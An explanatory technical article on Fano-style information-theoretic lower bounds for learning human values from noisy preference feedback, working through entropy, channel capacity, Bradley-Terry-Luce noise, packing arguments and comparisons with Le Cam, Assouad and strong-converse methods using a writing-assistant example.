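# Fano-style lower bounds on learning human values from noisy feedback

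## What does it mean to learn values through a noisy feedback channel?

Learning human values from feedback means inferring what people want from what they say and do, such as which of two answers they prefer, how many stars they give, or what they choose unprompted. AI developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. They generate pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask human raters to pick the better of each pair. They then fit a reward model, a function that assigns every answer a score, to make the observed picks as likely as possible, and train the language model to earn high scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, describes this procedure. Developers observe only the raters' picks, not the values behind them, and the picks are noisy because people misread,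 get tired, disagree with each other and change their minds.

Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable links, offers a way to study how that noise limits learning. A noisy answer carries a limited amount of information about the value system behind it, and Fano's inequality turns that limit into a minimum error for any learning method. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving impossibility results and arguably still the most versatile. Applying it to human values first requires a precise definition of the learning problem.

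### Target, channel, estimate, loss

The target, θ, is the value system the learner is trying to learn. It may be a reward function, a list of scores for the available options, or just a ranking of them. In the framework that Scarlett and Cevher use, θ belongs to a known set of possibilities. The learner asks n questions and receives answers Y1, …, Yn. The feedback channel is a probability rule that produces each answer, given the target and the question. The learner uses the answers to compute an estimate, θ̂, and a loss function ℓ(θ, θ̂) measures the estimate's error.

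The choice of loss can determine whether the same estimate counts as good or bad. The 0–1 loss is 0 for an exactly right estimate and 1 for any other, while squared distance is close to 0 when the error is small. Suppose a learner estimates every score with only a tiny error, but those errors swap the order of two nearly tied options. Its loss is close to 0 under squared distance between scores, but 1, the maximum, under the 0–1 loss on rankings.

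Most of what follows uses the example of a writing assistant that must find out whether its user wants frank or gentle criticism, so there are two possible targets. The assistant shows the user two comments on a draft, one of each kind, and asks which is better. The user is in a hurry and picks the kind they do not want with probability 0.2. The loss is 0 if the assistant identifies the correct target and 1 otherwise.

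This set-up assumes that there is one target, that it stays fixed during the questioning, and that the learner knows the channel's rule (the 0.2) but not θ. A user with no settled view about criticism does not fit these assumptions.

### Worst case and average case

The loss is random because the answers are. A method's risk is its expected loss, measured against the true target, and it generally depends on what that target is. For the writing assistant, the rule "believe the answer" errs with probability 0.2 for either kind of user, while "always assume frank" never errs with users who want frank criticism and always errs with the others. Neither rule is better for both kinds of user. *Minimax Theory* (Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman, 2010) starts from this difficulty in comparing procedures, and there are two standard ways to resolve it.

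One is to judge each method by its worst target. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any method can achieve:

R* = min over methods of (max over θ of the risk at θ).

"Always assume frank" has a worst-case risk of 1, and "believe the answer" has a worst-case risk of 0.2. No rule has a lower worst-case risk than 0.2, so the minimax risk after one answer is 0.2.

The other way is to average over targets using a prior, a probability distribution that gives how common each target is. The Bayes risk is the smallest average risk that any method can achieve under that prior. Suppose nine users in ten want frank criticism, and one user answers "gentle". The probability that a user wants frank criticism but answers "gentle" by mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability that a user wants gentle criticism and answers correctly is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so this user is still more likely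 to want frank criticism. The rule with the lowest average risk therefore ignores the answer and always guesses "frank", which gives a Bayes risk of 0.1.

More answers, each with its own independent 0.2 chance of error, change the figures as follows.

| Answers received | Minimax risk | Bayes risk (90% want frank) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.056 |

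The second answer does not reduce the minimax risk, because if it agrees with the first, the learner's guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two answers tie. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, use the case in the top row to show that a learner minimising its worst-case error may have to randomise. With no data, tossing a coin guarantees an error of 1/2, while any fixed guess has a worst-case error of 1.

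In every row the Bayes risk is lower than the minimax risk, and it can never be higher under any prior, because a method's worst case is at least as bad as its average. Most proofs about limits use this fact. To show that the minimax risk is large, it is enough to find one prior under which the Bayes risk is large, and Polyanskiy and Wu remark that all the lower-bound techniques in their book amount to choosing that prior well. For the writing assistant, that prior is an even split, under which the Bayes risk equals the minimax risk in every row. Such a prior usually exists, but not always. In Polyanskiy and Wu's counterexample, someone picks a whole number and the learner, with no data, loses a dollar if its guess is smaller. Under any prior, a large enough guess makes the average loss as small as one likes, so the Bayes risk is 0, yet the minimax risk is 1.

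For human values, the choice between the two is partly moral. The rule with an average error of 0.1 looks twice as good as the rule with 0.2, but it fails every user in the minority.

### How much an answer carries

Entropy measures uncertainty before any answer arrives. For possibilities with probabilities p1, p2, … it is

H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Two equally likely targets have an entropy of 1 bit, and the 90:10 split has 0.469. Polyanskiy and Wu explain the quantity through the game of twenty questions: if four possibilities have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and a player who asks about the likeliest first needs 1.75 yes/no questions on average.

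Mutual information is the uncertainty that the answers remove:

I(θ; Y) = H(θ) − H(θ | Y),

where H(θ | Y) is the average entropy left once the learner has seen Y. If the writing assistant starts from even odds, one answer moves it to 80:20, whose entropy is 0.722 bit, so the answer carried 0.278 bit. Starting from 90:10, the same answer carries only 0.105 bit on average. The table has that answer improving the Bayes risk by nothing at all, so information gained and error avoided are different quantities, and it takes an inequality to get from one to the other.

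KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how easily data can tell one probability distribution from another. For distributions P and Q over answers,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)).

A user who wants frankness picks the frank comment with probability 0.8, and one who wants gentleness picks it with probability 0.2. The divergence D between the first user's answer distribution, P, and the second's, Q, is therefore 0.8 × log₂ 4 + 0.2 × log₂ ¼ = 1.2 bits per answer. Divergence adds across independent answers, so ten answers give 12 bits. *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning* (Scarlett, 2024) shows that if the answers come from Q, the chance that n of them show the proportions typical of P falls roughly as 2 to the power −nD. This puts the chance that a user who wants gentleness picks the frank comment in exactly eight of ten trials at about 1 in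 4,000. The exact figure is about 1 in 13,600, so the rule gives only a rough order of magnitude. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and infinite when P can produce an answer that Q never does, since a single such answer rules Q out. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of target and answer and the one they would have if they were independent.

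Processing the answers cannot add information about the target. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on θ only through Y, then I(θ; Z) ≤ I(θ; Y). For example, if a clerk copies down the user's answer and gets it wrong one time in ten, the record is wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the information about the target falls from 0.278 bit to 0.173. The estimate θ̂ is also computed from the answers, so it can hold no more information about θ than they did, however large the model that computes it. Other knowledge about people can help, but in this set-up it enters as a prior. The same reasoning applies inside the person. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models feedback as a chain of two channels, from what someone wants to what they judge and from the judgement to what they report.

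Mutual information depends on the prior, as the drop from 0.278 to 0.105 bit showed. The channel's capacity, C, is the largest mutual information that one use of the channel can carry over all input distributions, so it does not depend on the prior.

For a yes/no answer that noise flips with probability ε, the derivation takes a few lines. Let T be the answer the person would give without noise, and Y the answer the learner gets. Mutual information is symmetric, so one may write I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T). Once T is known, the only thing uncertain about Y is whether the flip happened, and the entropy of that event is

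h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)),

whatever T was. And H(Y) cannot exceed 1 bit, because Y has only two values. So I(T; Y) ≤ 1 − h(ε). If T is a fair coin, then Y is one too, H(Y) equals 1, and the bound holds with equality. Hence

C = 1 − h(ε).

At ε = 0.2, h is 0.722 and the capacity is 0.278 bits. The capacity is 0.531 bits at ε = 0.1, 0.029 bits at ε = 0.4, and zero at ε = 0.5, where the answer is random. At ε = 1 the capacity is back to a full bit, because a learner who knows that a person always says the opposite of what they mean can reverse every answer.

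If the noise affects each answer independently, n answers carry at most nC bits. Ten answers at ε = 0.2 carry at most 2.78 bits, while identifying one of a thousand equally likely value systems takes nearly 10. Ordinary questions may carry much less than this limit. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that messages can travel over a noisy channel at any rate below capacity with almost no error, but his method encodes long stretches of the message jointly, and nobody designs questions like "which comment is better?" to do that.

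### The usual channel for "which do you prefer?"

A constant flip probability is a crude model of preference, since people rarely err between a good meal and a spoiled one and often do between two decent ones. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model lets the noise depend on how close the options are. Each option has a score s, and

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)/σ)).

The log-odds of preferring a equal the difference in scores divided by σ, the noise scale. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance of preferring a, a gap of one σ gives 73 percent, and a gap of two gives 88. The user who errs one time in five corresponds to a gap of about 1.39σ. The older Thurstone model replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, so a gap of one σ gives 84 percent. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) treat both models as members of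 one family in which the choice probability is a fixed increasing function of (s_a − s_b)/σ.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. The scores are therefore not identifiable, which means that even unlimited feedback could not determine them. Shah and colleagues deal with this by requiring the scores to sum to zero. They also assume that σ is known. If it were unknown, the scores would still not be identifiable, because doubling σ and all the scores together leaves every probability unchanged.

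Both models can be derived by assuming that each option's utility is the sum of a common part and a random part, and that the person picks the option with the larger total. Normally distributed random parts give Thurstone's model, and random parts with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give BTL. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) presents a version in which the random part is private to each person and varies across a population. The random part could equally be read as one person's wavering from day to day. The formula is the same under both readings, but θ is a score common to people who differ under the first and what a single person values under the second.

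Much current research still assumes BTL. *RENEW* (2026), for instance, fits it to human choices between short stretches of simulated behaviour, and uses the result to correct a system's model of its environment instead of its goals. The model also extends beyond pairs. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a person choosing from any set picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). With two options, this is BTL with β = 1/σ. People choose at random when β = 0 and approach perfect consistency as β grows. The choice can be between switching a robot off and letting it carry on, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) likewise describes ratings, corrections and demonstrations as choices from a set.

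### Lower bounds and upper bounds

An upper bound on the minimax risk means that some method's risk never exceeds a given value, whatever the target. We can prove one by exhibiting such a method and analysing it. A lower bound means that every method has at least a given risk at some target, so its proof must cover all possible methods, including those that nobody has invented.

For the writing assistant with one answer, the lower bound has a short proof. A method's error depends only on the probability a that it outputs "frank" after the answer "frank", and the probability b that it outputs "frank" after the answer "gentle". Its error is 0.8(1 − a) + 0.2(1 − b) for a user who wants "frank" and 0.2a + 0.8b for a user who wants "gentle". The average of the two is 0.5 − 0.3(a − b), which is at least 0.2 because a − b is at most 1. The worse of the two errors is therefore also at least 0.2.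 "Believe the answer" achieves 0.2, so the upper and lower bounds match.

An argument about the limits of learning values needs a lower bound on error. If every existing reward model misjudges one user in five, that gives only an upper bound on the lowest achievable error, and perhaps a loose one, since a better algorithm may appear. The calculation with a and b applies to every algorithm, however much computing power it uses, because the bound depends on the information in the answers. The error can fall below this bound only if the problem itself changes, for example through a third answer, a less hurried user, or reliable knowledge of which users are common.

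A minimax lower bound guarantees only that each method does badly on some target, which may not be the target of the person giving feedback. Upper and lower bounds also do not always agree. Shah and colleagues match them up to constant factors for scores under BTL and Thurstone noise, but Scarlett warns that in data problems, unlike in communication, researchers often have to settle for the right rate of growth, and that the models simple enough to analyse may be too simple.

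## How does Fano's inequality turn limited information into a minimum error?

With two possible targets, a few lines of algebra gave the lowest error any method can reach, but people's values differ in more than one way. Suppose the writing assistant must learn four of its user's preferences about criticism: frank or gentle, brief or detailed, about style or about argument, and with or without suggested rewrites. That gives 2⁴ = 16 candidate value systems, all equally likely at the start. The assistant may ask any yes/no questions, and noise flips each answer independently with probability 0.2. How many answers does it need to identify the right system with at most a 10% chance of error?

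Repeating the algebra for every way of choosing among 16 systems would be impractical. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano set out in notes for a 1952 course at MIT, avoids this by counting bits. A learner that is rarely wrong has little uncertainty left, so the answers must have removed nearly all of its initial uncertainty, and each answer can remove only a limited number of bits.

### The inequality and its proof

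Let V be the number of the true system, from 1 to M, let V̂ be the learner's guess, and let P_e be the probability that V̂ ≠ V. The sharp form of Fano's inequality is

H(V | V̂) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1),

where h is the entropy of a yes/no event, as before. The right side is the most uncertainty about the true system that can remain if the guess is wrong only a fraction P_e of the time.

The proof introduces an error indicator E, which is 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. Anyone who knows V and V̂ also knows E, so H(V | V̂) = H(V, E | V̂). The chain rule for entropy splits the uncertainty about a pair into the uncertainty about one member and what then remains about the other:

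H(V, E | V̂) = H(E | V̂) + H(V | V̂, E).

H(E | V̂) is at most h(P_e), because E is a yes/no event with probability P_e and knowing V̂ cannot increase its entropy. H(V | V̂, E) is at most P_e log₂(M − 1). If the guess is right, V equals V̂ and no uncertainty remains. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability P_e, V is one of the M − 1 other systems, which leaves at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

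To bring in the answers Y, note that H(V | V̂) = log₂ M − I(V; V̂) when the M systems are equally likely, and that by data processing I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y). Hence

log₂ M − I(V; Y) ≤ h(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1).

Most papers use a weaker form that is easier to solve for P_e. Replacing h(P_e) by its maximum of 1 bit, and M − 1 by M, gives

P_e ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M,

where log 2 is 1 if the unit is bits.

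For the 16 systems, log₂ M is 4 bits, and n answers carry at most 0.278n bits. With P_e = 0.1, the weak form requires 0.278n ≥ 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, so n ≥ 9.4 and at least 10 answers are needed. The sharp form allows at most h(0.1) + 0.1 × log₂ 15 = 0.469 + 0.391 = 0.860 bits of remaining uncertainty. The answers must supply the other 3.140 bits, which requires at least 12 answers.

Twelve answers are necessary, but nothing so far shows that they are sufficient. One simple method is to ask about each trait separately and take the majority answer for each. With nine questions on each of three traits and seven on the fourth, 34 in all, the error is 8.9%.

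The weak form is nearly as strong as the sharp form when M is large, but Scarlett and Cevher point out that it is meaningless for M = 2, because its right side is never positive in that case. The sharp form still works for M = 2, and it gives a minimum error of exactly 0.2 for the original frank-or-gentle problem with one answer.

### From naming a candidate to estimating a target

A learner usually estimates scores or a reward function instead of choosing from a list of 16 value systems, and its estimate may match none of the candidates that a proof considers. In four steps, the standard argument turns this estimation problem into a problem of naming the correct candidate.

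1. Choose a packing: M targets θ_1, …, θ_M, any two of them at least a distance ε apart.
2. Suppose that the true target is one of these, picked at random. A method's worst case over all targets is at least as bad as its average over these M.
3. Round the estimate to the nearest candidate. If the estimate lies within ε/2 of the true candidate, it lies more than ε/2 from every other, by the triangle inequality, so rounding gives the right index. A wrong index therefore means that the estimate was at least ε/2 from the truth.
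4. If the loss is Φ(distance) for some increasing function Φ, such as the square, every wrong index costs at least Φ(ε/2).

Fano's inequality limits how rarely the index can be wrong, so

R* ≥ Φ(ε/2) × (1 − (I(V; Y) + log 2)/log M).

The rounding happens only in the proof. Anyone with a good estimate could use it to identify the right candidate, so when the answers carry too little information to identify the candidate, no good estimate exists.

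It remains to limit I(V; Y). One limit is the capacity, nC. Another is the average KL divergence between pairs of candidates,

I(V; Y) ≤ (1/M²) Σ_v Σ_w D(P_v‖P_w),

where P_v is the distribution of all the answers if θ_v is the target. For the 16 systems, capacity gives the better result. A question that splits the systems into two halves has a divergence of 1.2 bits for half the pairs and zero for the rest, an average of 0.6 bits per answer against a capacity of 0.278.

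KL divergence is more useful than capacity when the candidates are close together, because it shrinks as they become more similar and capacity does not. In the BTL model, if the log-odds of an answer are x under one candidate and x′ under another, the divergence is at most (x − x′)²/8 nats. Halving the gap in log-odds therefore cuts this limit to a quarter, which quadruples the lower bound on the number of answers needed.

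### Many candidates or well-separated ones

A good packing has many candidates, so that the right one is hard to identify, and wide gaps between them, so that choosing the wrong one produces a large error. The answers must also look nearly the same under every candidate. These aims conflict, and Scarlett and Cevher note that people often regard choosing the candidates as something of an art.

Suppose the assistant now has to estimate the strengths of d traits. Each question concerns one trait, the log-odds of "yes" equal that trait's strength, and the loss is the total squared error. In the proof, we can choose any δ > 0 and let every strength be either +δ or −δ, which gives 2^d candidates. A small δ makes the candidates hard to tell apart, but it also means that each mistake adds little to the loss.

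If the packing keeps all 2^d candidates, the closest pairs differ in only one trait, so a wrong index guarantees a loss of only δ², however many traits there are. On average, two candidates differ in half their traits, so the n answers carry at most nδ²/4 nats. Setting this bound equal to a quarter of log M gives δ² = 0.69d/n, and for d ≥ 4 the minimum risk is about 0.35d/n.

This bound is far too low when d is large. Each trait receives about n/d answers, so if the true strengths are near zero, estimating each one separately gives a total squared error of about 4d²/n. That error grows in proportion to d², while the bound grows only in proportion to d, so either a much better method exists or the packing is poor.

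The packing is poor, and the Varshamov-Gilbert construction from the theory of error-correcting codes gives a better one. For d ≥ 8, it gives at least 2^(d/8) strings of d plus and minus signs, any two of which differ in at least d/8 places. One can build such a set by picking any string, deleting all strings that differ from it in fewer than d/8 places, and repeating with those that remain. Each pick deletes at most about 2^(0.544d) of the 2^d strings, so the process lasts for at least 2^(0.456d) picks, more than the 2^(d/8) required.

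With these candidates, log M is at least d/8 bits instead of d, but a wrong index now means a loss of at least dδ²/8. The divergence between any two candidates over all n answers is at most nδ²/2 nats. Setting this bound to a quarter of log M, as before, gives a minimum risk of 0.0027d²/n for d ≥ 32. Separate estimation therefore has the best possible rate, d²/n, for weak preferences.

The constant is about 1,500 times smaller than the simple method's constant of 4, and the new bound overtakes the simple method's bound only beyond 128 traits. A bound like this is good evidence about how error grows with the number of traits, but a poor guide to how many labels to buy.

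All the candidates here lie near zero. Scarlett and Cevher call this the local approach and recommend it for targets with a finite number of parameters. For a reward function with no fixed list of parameters, they suggest a global approach, which packs as many candidates as possible into the whole space. This approach limits the information by using a cover, which is a set of N reference distributions such that each candidate's answer distribution is within KL divergence κ of one of them. The answers then carry at most log N + κ of information about which candidate is the true one.

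### Near misses and unequal priors

Fano's inequality counts a guess with one wrong trait as a complete failure. Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, accept any guess within a distance t of the truth. If one guess can cover at most N_t of the M candidates in this way, then

P(distance > t) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log(M/N_t).

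The proof is almost the same, except that E now indicates whether the guess is too far off, and a guess that is close enough still leaves up to N_t possibilities. Suppose the assistant may get one of the four traits wrong. Each guess is then close enough to five systems, itself and the four that differ from it in one trait. The sharp version of this inequality requires only 4 answers, compared with 12 for an exact match.

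Distance-based Fano can also replace a Varshamov-Gilbert packing. The proof keeps every candidate and uses the distance threshold t to ignore pairs that are too close. Scarlett and Cevher find this approach entirely elementary for estimating a vector with few non-zero entries from linear measurements, while the older proof had to show that a packing with special statistical properties exists.

Duchi and Wainwright also cover continuous targets, replacing counts with volumes. Suppose the desired frankness of criticism is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assistant must come within 0.01 of it with 90% probability. One guess covers at most 0.02 of the scale, so the ratio M/N_t becomes 50. By the bound, the assistant needs at least 4.08 bits, or 15 answers at 0.278 bits each.

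Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014), in *On Bayes risk lower bounds*, show that these are cases of one inequality. For any prior, and any loss that takes only the values 0 and 1,

Bayes risk ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log(1/p_max),

where p_max is the largest prior probability that a single guess can cover. With M equally likely candidates it is 1/M, with near misses allowed it is N_t/M, and on the frankness scale it is 0.02.

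A short proof explains why p_max appears. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, reduce the whole problem to one yes/no event, "the guess is right". Imagine replacing the real answers with ones drawn from a distribution Q that has no connection with the target. The guess is then right with some probability q, which is at most p_max. With the real answers it is right with probability p. By data processing, this single event cannot separate real answers from unconnected ones better than the answers themselves do, so

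p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ average KL divergence of the real answers from Q.

The left side is at least p log(1/q) − log 2. If Q is the distribution of answers averaged over targets, the right side equals I. Rearranging then gives the inequality.

The general formula can be weak when the prior is uneven. Suppose one of the 16 systems fits a quarter of users and each of the other 15 fits an equal share of the rest. Then p_max is 1/4, and the formula requires only 3 answers. *An information diffusion Fano inequality* (Braun and Pokutta, 2015) keeps the entropy term h for any prior and any definition of "close enough", which raises the requirement to 5. But Fano's original inequality, with this prior's entropy of 3.74 bits in place of log M, requires 11. The general formula is therefore most useful for continuous targets, where the original does not apply.

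Chen and colleagues extend their result to any non-negative loss. The Bayes risk is at least t/2, where t is the largest value such that at most ¼e^(−2I) of the prior probability lies within a loss of t of any one guess, with I in nats. On the frankness scale, with distance as the loss, this bound is 1/16 before any questions are answered. The best guess at that point, 0.5, has an average error of 1/4, which is four times the bound.

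### When other methods beat Fano

Le Cam's method compares only two targets and uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If both targets are equally likely, the best possible test errs with probability exactly ½(1 − TV). For two targets at distance ε, then,

R* ≥ Φ(ε/2) × ½(1 − TV).

For the frank-or-gentle problem with three answers, TV is 0.792 and the true minimum error is 0.104. Those answers carry 0.594 bits, from which the sharp form of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.081. Le Cam's method is the better choice when the difficulty is telling two targets apart, but it gives weak bounds when there are many things to learn. In the problem with d trait strengths, a single pair of targets can give a bound that grows as d/n but never as d²/n.

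Assouad's lemma applies a two-point test to every trait and adds up the results. If each wrong trait costs c, then

R* ≥ (cd/2) × (1 − TV),

where TV is the largest distance between the answers of two targets that differ in a single trait. Suppose the assistant spends 12 questions evenly on its four traits. Each trait gets three answers, so the expected number of wrong traits is at least 4 × 0.104 = 0.416, and majority voting achieves exactly that. The same 12 answers carry 2.38 bits, from which Fano's inequality gives a 22% chance of naming the wrong system, and hence at least 0.22 wrong traits.

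The gap is much wider for the d trait strengths. Assouad's lemma, with the standard inequality TV ≤ √(D/2) for D in nats, gives a minimum risk of about 0.30d²/n, roughly a hundred times the Fano bound of 0.0027d²/n. Assouad's lemma also needs no packing.

Venkataramanan and Johnson (2017), in *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, report that a detailed comparison by Bin Yu found little practical difference between Fano's and Assouad's methods, and they quote Lucien Birgé's view that Fano could replace Assouad in almost any practical case. This is fair for rates of growth, but the factor of a hundred matters when the bound's numerical value is needed. Fano has the advantage when the loss does not split into separate traits. For example, if a user cares about only one of d features and the learner must find it, the difficulty grows with log d, which Fano's inequality captures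 directly.

The rate-distortion converse keeps mutual information but replaces Fano's inequality with an exact minimum. The rate-distortion function R(Δ) is the smallest mutual information between target and estimate that allows an expected loss of at most Δ. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, use it to decide how much of a complex environment a learning agent should try to model. It also yields a lower bound in one line:

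nC ≥ I(θ; Y) ≥ I(θ; θ̂) ≥ R(Δ),

so the learner needs at least R(Δ)/C answers.

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on R(Δ), so under the same prior and loss it can never give a stronger bound than R(Δ) itself. For naming one of 16 equally likely systems with 10% error, both give a minimum of 3.140 bits, or 12 answers. They differ if the assistant may instead get 10% of traits wrong on average. R(Δ) is then 4 × (1 − h(0.1)) = 2.12 bits, which takes at least 8 answers. Fano's inequality applies because an average of 0.4 wrong traits means at most a 40% chance of any mistake, but it gives a minimum of only 1.47 bits, or 6 answers. The drawback of R(Δ) is that it has a simple formula only in special cases like this one.

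### The strong converse

Suppose the user of the 16-system assistant makes no mistakes, so each answer carries a full bit. The weak form then requires at least three answers for a 10% error. But three yes/no answers can sort 16 systems into at most eight groups, so no method could be right more than half the time. Each missing bit halves the best possible chance of success, while Fano's lower bound on the error falls linearly as information increases.

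The same thing happens with noise, and for this channel a counting argument shows by how much. After n answers the learner has one of 2ⁿ possible strings of yes and no. Its method assigns each string to one of the 16 systems, so a system gets 2ⁿ/16 strings on average. For each system, one string contains no flipped answers, n strings contain one flip, n(n − 1)/2 contain two, and so on, and strings with fewer flips are more likely. No method can do better than one that gives every system its 2ⁿ/16 most likely strings. With 12 answers, that is 256 strings per system: the one without flips, the 12 with one flip, the 66 with two, and 177 of the 220 with three. Their probabilities add up to 0.748, so the error is at least 25%.

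| Answers | Minimum error, weak Fano | Minimum error, sharp Fano | Minimum error, counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 42% | 59% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 31% |
| 12 | none | 7% | 25% |
| 15 | none | none | 16% |
| 20 | none | none | 8% |

With 19 answers, the counting bound is still 10.6%, so the assistant needs at least 20 answers, not 12. The simple method works with 34, so the true requirement is between 20 and 34.

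The gap is much wider in larger problems. With 56 yes/no traits, 100 answers carry at most 27.8 of the 56 bits needed. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error of 49%, while the counting argument gives more than 99%.

In information theory, a strong converse shows that with too few answers, the error tends to 1 as the problem grows. Fano's inequality gives only a weak converse, which shows that the error stays above some constant. If the answers supply a fraction α of log M, its lower bound on the error tends to 1 − α.

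Venkataramanan and Johnson prove strong converses for a wide class of problems by comparing the real answers with ones that have no connection to the target. From unconnected answers, a learner names the right candidate with probability 1/M. If the answers it sees are at most γ times likelier under the true candidate than under the unconnected source, its chance of success rises to at most γ/M. Allowing for unusually informative answers, this gives

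P_e ≥ 1 − γ/M − P(likelihood ratio > γ).

In the yes/no channel, the likelihood ratio is typically about 2^(nC), so the chance of success is small whenever nC is well below log₂ M.

The method applies to estimating probability densities, training classifiers that select their own queries, and recovering sparse vectors. In each case, it shows that the error probability tends to 1, whereas the Fano argument only bounds it below by a constant. For sparse vectors, it also improves the lower bound on mean-squared error by a factor of nearly 8.

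But their claim that the method can always replace Fano's inequality and give tighter bounds is too strong for small problems. For 16 systems and ten answers, with coin tosses as the unconnected source, their general formula gives no positive bound, while the sharp form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 15%.

A strong converse applies only below (log M)/C answers, which is 14.4 for the 16 systems. With more answers, Shannon's theorem allows the error to vanish as the problem grows, if the questions are designed jointly. The errors that remain in the table at 15 and 20 answers come from the small number of questions.

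## How much information does one human answer carry?

The writing assistant's user had a one-in-five chance of answering each question wrongly, so each answer could carry at most 0.278 bits. Under BTL, the error rate depends on how close the two options are, so the information in an answer does too.

Suppose a person picks their preferred option with probability p. The learner knows p but starts with even odds on which option the person prefers. This is the yes/no channel with a flip rate of 1 − p, so one answer carries 1 − h(p) bits.

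| Probability of picking the preferred option | Score gap under BTL | Information in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20σ | 0.007 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.41σ | 0.029 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.85σ | 0.119 bits |
| 0.8 | 1.39σ | 0.278 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.20σ | 0.531 bits |
| 0.99 | 4.60σ | 0.919 bits |

If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.9, a majority vote over three answers identifies the preferred option with more than 95% reliability. At p = 0.6, the same reliability takes about 65 answers. At p = 0.55, a thousand answers carry at most 7 bits of information, which 14 answers at p = 0.9 could also carry.

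### Why close calls teach little

The quantity 1 − h(p) is the KL divergence between the person's answer and a fair coin toss. The Fano bounds above relied on the fact that, in the BTL model, the KL divergence between answers with log-odds x and x′ is at most (x − x′)²/8 nats. A fair coin toss has log-odds 0, so 1 − h(p) is tiny for close calls, where the answer's log-odds are also near 0.

Let p be the probability of "yes" when its log-odds are x, and define A(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). Then ln p = x − A(x) and ln(1 − p) = −A(x). Putting these into the definition of KL divergence gives, in nats,

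D = A(x′) − A(x) − p(x′ − x).

The slope of A at x is exactly p, so D is the height of the curve A at x′ above its tangent at x. By Taylor's theorem, that height is ½(x′ − x)² times the second derivative of A at some point between x and x′. The second derivative is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of "yes" at that point, and q(1 − q) never exceeds ¼. Hence

D ≤ (x − x′)²/8.

When two options differ in score by Δ, the log-odds that a person picks the higher-scoring one are Δ/σ, compared with zero for a coin toss. One answer therefore carries at most (Δ/σ)²/8 nats about which option the person prefers. If the person picks the preferred option with probability p = 0.6, this bound is 0.030 bits, close to the exact value of 0.029. At p = 0.9 the bound is 0.87 bits, but the exact value is 0.53. The bound is therefore a good estimate only when the person is nearly as likely to pick either option.

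Close calls seem to be common in practice. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of paired language-model answers (PKU, HelpSteer, Ultra and Skywork) and estimated how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other in each pair. Most of these probabilities are around one half in PKU but well away from it in Skywork. For some collections, the estimates come from a calibrated preference model, so they depend on how well that model matches people's preferences.

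### How noise reveals the strength of a preference

A user who prefers frank comments to gentle ones and never errs picks the frank comment every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. Their answers reveal only which kind they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, the user errs less often when the preference is stronger, so the error rate measures its strength. That strength matters when the assistant must weigh frankness against something else, such as a longer wait for the comment.

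*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves an extreme version of this. A person chooses between an option worth 0 and an option worth θ, where θ is an integer from 1 to M. A perfectly rational person always takes the second option, so their behaviour carries no information about θ. Someone following the BTL rule takes it with a different probability for each θ. If the learner knows the noise scale, those probabilities identify θ exactly and carry all log₂ M bits.

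The result concerns the exact choice probabilities, which a learner could know only after unlimited answers. A single choice carries far less information than those probabilities. If θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and σ is 1, one choice carries 0.026 bits about θ, and the learner needs a little over 40 choices to identify θ correctly 90% of the time.

Errors other than random noise can also make behaviour more informative, as long as they depend on what the person values. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner must work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead all merge in much the same way, so the learner gets about 0.006 bits. When drivers plan only three steps ahead, those who care enough about speed try to overtake by going off the road, and the learner gets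 about 1 bit out of a possible 2.

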